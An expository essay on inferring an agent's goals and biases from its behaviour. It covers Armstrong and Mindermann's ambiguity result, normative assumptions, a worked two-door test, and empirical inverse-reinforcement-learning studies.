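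A standard that used no prior would avoid the problem. One candidate is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every other policy does too, if the class contains all computable environments. If a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches $\pi$'s and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so $\pi$ is still Pareto optimal. This environment needs only finitely many states, so the standard also fails to rule out any policy for much smaller classes.

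Another candidate is the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages a policy's value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. With a different prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

"Error relative to AIXI" is therefore undefined until someone specifies the prior. The agent that always takes the safe option errs on most days under one universal prior and never errs under another.

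A different prior cannot explain every fault. With any universal prior, AIXI learns the true value of its own policy. An agent with noisy calculations that keeps expecting 0.89 and receiving 0.84 is therefore not AIXI with an unusual prior. To test for such a persistent gap, an observer must know what the agent expects, and no finite record is conclusive.

### Many pairs of goal and fault

Even with the prior fixed, the observer has to work out what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and $p$ is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann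 assume the observer knows all of $\pi$, so watching for longer would not help.

Every reward function fits, because one can always define a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. Three pairs are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing, and would act this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do in each situation, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always picks the worst action.

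Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair, as a universal prior would, does not determine which pair is right. Applying $p$ to $R$ generates $\pi$ for any pair that fits, so no such pair can have a much shorter description than $\pi$. Each of the three pairs above needs only a description of $\pi$ and a few extra instructions. For example, if the shortest description of $\pi$ took a million bits, these pairs might take a million and a hundred, and no other pair that fits could be much shorter.

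They also argue, without proving it, that any pair people would accept as reasonable is longer. It would have to include the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind when the question is framed differently. Such a pair therefore contains information that is not in $\pi$.

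Even if an observer could rule out the three simple pairs, it could not rule out the reverse of the true pair, in which the person wants the opposite of $R$ and the planner reverses every goal before acting on it. This pair produces the same behavior as the true pair and takes only a few more bits to describe. A universal machine could be chosen to give the true pair the shortest description, but the observer would have to know which pair is true to choose it.

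The same difficulty appears in economics without such contrived agents. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from choices over time. To explain why people in the same situation choose differently, economists usually assume that each person has passing preferences that the observer cannot see, and chooses perfectly given those preferences. These passing preferences can produce the Boltzmann rule, just as noise in the agent's calculations can. An agent that opens the left door 64% of the time could therefore be miscalculating the other 36% of the time, or choosing correctly every time while its tastes vary.

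An observer who knows how the agent plans cannot fully determine its goal from its behaviour either. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even when the observer knows how the world responds to actions and how much the agent discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential". A potential is like a bonus that the agent receives when it enters a state and must give back, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves.

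### Testing the agent at the two doors

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, propose three:

- The agent plans in the same way in similar situations.
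- The agent's planning is close to optimal.
- The observer knows the agent's goal in some tasks.

Assuming that the agent always plans in the same way is not enough by itself, because an agent that consistently minimises the reverse of its goal would satisfy that assumption. Adding either of the other assumptions excludes that agent.

A specification with a definite fault rule already assumes that the agent plans consistently, so an observer can compare complete specifications and look for a situation in which they predict different choices. Suppose the agent remembers "A: left" and "B: right" and takes the safe option. It may be allowing for wrong labels, which lowers its probability for left to 0.730. It may instead be an exact reasoner that values the safe option at 0.92, perhaps because it dislikes risk. The table adds two more explanations and shows what each predicts for other reports.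 The figures in brackets are the agent's values for the left door and the safe option.

| Explanation | A: left, B: right | A: left | A: left, B: left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for 20% of labels being wrong | Safe (0.730, 0.8) | Door (0.84, 0.8) | Door (0.911, 0.8) |
| Exact, values the safe option at 0.92 | Safe (0.857, 0.92) | Safe (0.9, 0.92) | Door (0.931, 0.92) |
| Exact, values the safe option at 0.88 | Safe (0.857, 0.88) | Door (0.9, 0.88) | Door (0.931, 0.88) |
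| Takes the square root of the correct odds | Safe (0.710, 0.8) | Safe (0.75, 0.8) | Safe (0.786, 0.8) |

A single report from A distinguishes the agent that doubts its labels from the exact agent that values the safe option at 0.92. If the agent being tested takes the safe option after that report, the observer can have both sources report left, which distinguishes the exact agent from the one that underweights evidence.

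None of these reports distinguishes the agent that doubts its labels from the exact agent that values the safe option at 0.88, so the observer has to vary the payoffs. If the prize is worth 1.05 instead of 1, the exact agent values the left door at 0.90 after the conflicting reports and opens it. The agent that doubts its labels values that door at 0.77 and still takes the safe option.

The observer can also find the smallest prize that makes the agent open the door, once after A's report alone and once after the conflicting reports. B's contrary report raises this prize by 5% for an exact agent and by 15% for the agent that doubts its labels. The test works however much either agent values the safe option, because that value doesn't affect the percentages.

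The test assumes that a prize 5% larger is worth 5% more to the agent. The observer can avoid this assumption by replacing the safe option with a ticket that wins the same prize with a known probability of 0.8. After the conflicting reports, the exact agent opens the door because 0.857 is more than 0.8, while the agent that doubts its labels takes the ticket.

If the agent's choices are noisy, the observer needs many of them. With a Boltzmann rule and $\beta=10$, the agent that doubts its labels would open the door after A's report 60% of the time, and the exact agent that values the safe option at 0.92 would open it 45% of the time. An observer who started with even odds would typically need about 70 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1.

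These tests work because the agent is unsure where the prize is. If A were never wrong, every agent in the table would open the door A named, and the observer would learn nothing about which explanation was right. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for choices between two options. A person's preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, and uncertain decisions can reveal them exactly even if the person does not choose optimally.

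A known fault can also reveal a goal. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for their preferred reward, so an observer who knows they are optimistic learns which one they prefer.

No test can rule out the possibility that the agent is exact and its only goal is to do what an agent that doubts its labels would do. To reject this possibility, the observer must assume that agents do not have such goals.

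### Inferring faults from behaviour

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together. In their examples, agents walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Some of them discount a reward $d$ steps away by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$, which makes them change their minds as a temptation gets close. One agent, Alice, heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. The program infers that her choices are very noisy or that she did not foresee the temptation. If she did not foresee it, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but only slightly, since she gave in to the donuts.

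They compared the program's conclusions with people's judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew all the relevant facts and had chosen the café before. These people gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it.
- They gave 71 other people no such background and asked them to explain one of two walks. The program and these people agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both found false beliefs and simple preferences more likely than temptation.
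- They showed 50 people three walks, two of which ended at the donut store. The program gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A program that allowed only for random noise concluded that the agent preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points around the 54%, but with 50 people a 95% margin should be about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The experiments measure agreement with human judges, because nobody knows the true goal of an invented agent. They therefore support the view that people share assumptions about faults, but they don't show that those assumptions are correct.

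Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating agents and choosing their goals. The agents moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. The twelve kinds of agent included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and noisy versions of each. A neural network learned how the agents planned, then inferred the rewards from their behaviour. The researchers scored it by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum.

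| How the observer treats the agent's planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67.0 |
| Assumes it follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7 |
| Learns it from 7,000 examples with known goals | 89.5 |
| Starts from optimal planning, then learns the planning and the goals together | 86.4 |
| Learns both together with no starting assumption | 2.6 |

The method with no starting assumption predicted the agents' actions best. For optimal agents in new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the method that started from optimal planning. But the goals it inferred were almost worthless. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and it shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence for a particular way of dividing behavior into goal and fault.

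The network lowered the scores because it was only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model of planning, the score for optimal agents rose from 86–89 to 98.1. But the exact model scored only 8.7 on agents that followed the Boltzmann rule. A precise assumption about faults is therefore very useful, but it can ruin the results if it is wrong.

An observer can also tell a computational limit from a different goal by making a problem harder without changing what its solution is worth. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) describe an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star when the path is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when finding the orange star takes a longer search. The stars' rewards have not changed, so the agent's ability to search must be limited. The Boltzmann rule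 cannot explain this, because it depends only on the true value of each action. Jacob and colleagues instead infer how long each agent searches before acting, which they call its inference budget.

In the maze experiment, five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This was an easy test, since the agents followed exactly the kind of rule the method assumed.

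The results for people were less clear. Jacob and colleagues used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener. When they fitted budgets by the players' skill, the method identified the right colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they fitted budgets by the difficulty of the round, it did worse (82.7% against 83.5%). In chess it predicted 44.17% of human moves, against 43.77% for an established method that varies how the search explores. The inferred budgets were more informative than these small differences in accuracy. Stronger chess players had larger budgets, and so did players with more time per move. Time per move is known independently of the model, so its link to the budget is evidence that the budget measures how much people think.

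In the chess experiment, however, Jacob and colleagues did not infer goals. They first learned to value positions from about six million moves, then held those values fixed while they estimated budgets from a smaller set. This was reasonable because chess players generally want to win. But it again assumes a known goal, which would be harder to justify for someone choosing where to eat.

Many applications do not try to infer faults. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published such application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. These methods model people as rational apart from random shocks, which may be good enough for familiar journeys. But if many travellers wrongly believe that a certain road is fast, researchers using such a method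 could conclude that those travellers like it.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes gathering more informative observations by watching an agent in several different groups, then rejecting any reward function that explains its behaviour in one group but not another. If the groups differ enough, only shifts specific to each state remain undetermined. The method assumes that the agents follow a known rule of noisy choice, so it narrows down their goals but does not identify their faults.

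An observer may not need to settle on one explanation to predict what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system could take in a new situation, given all the world models it could have in light of its past behaviour. In the two-door case, an observer who cannot tell whether the agent doubts its labels or values the safe option at 0.88 can still predict that it will open the left door when both sources indicate left.
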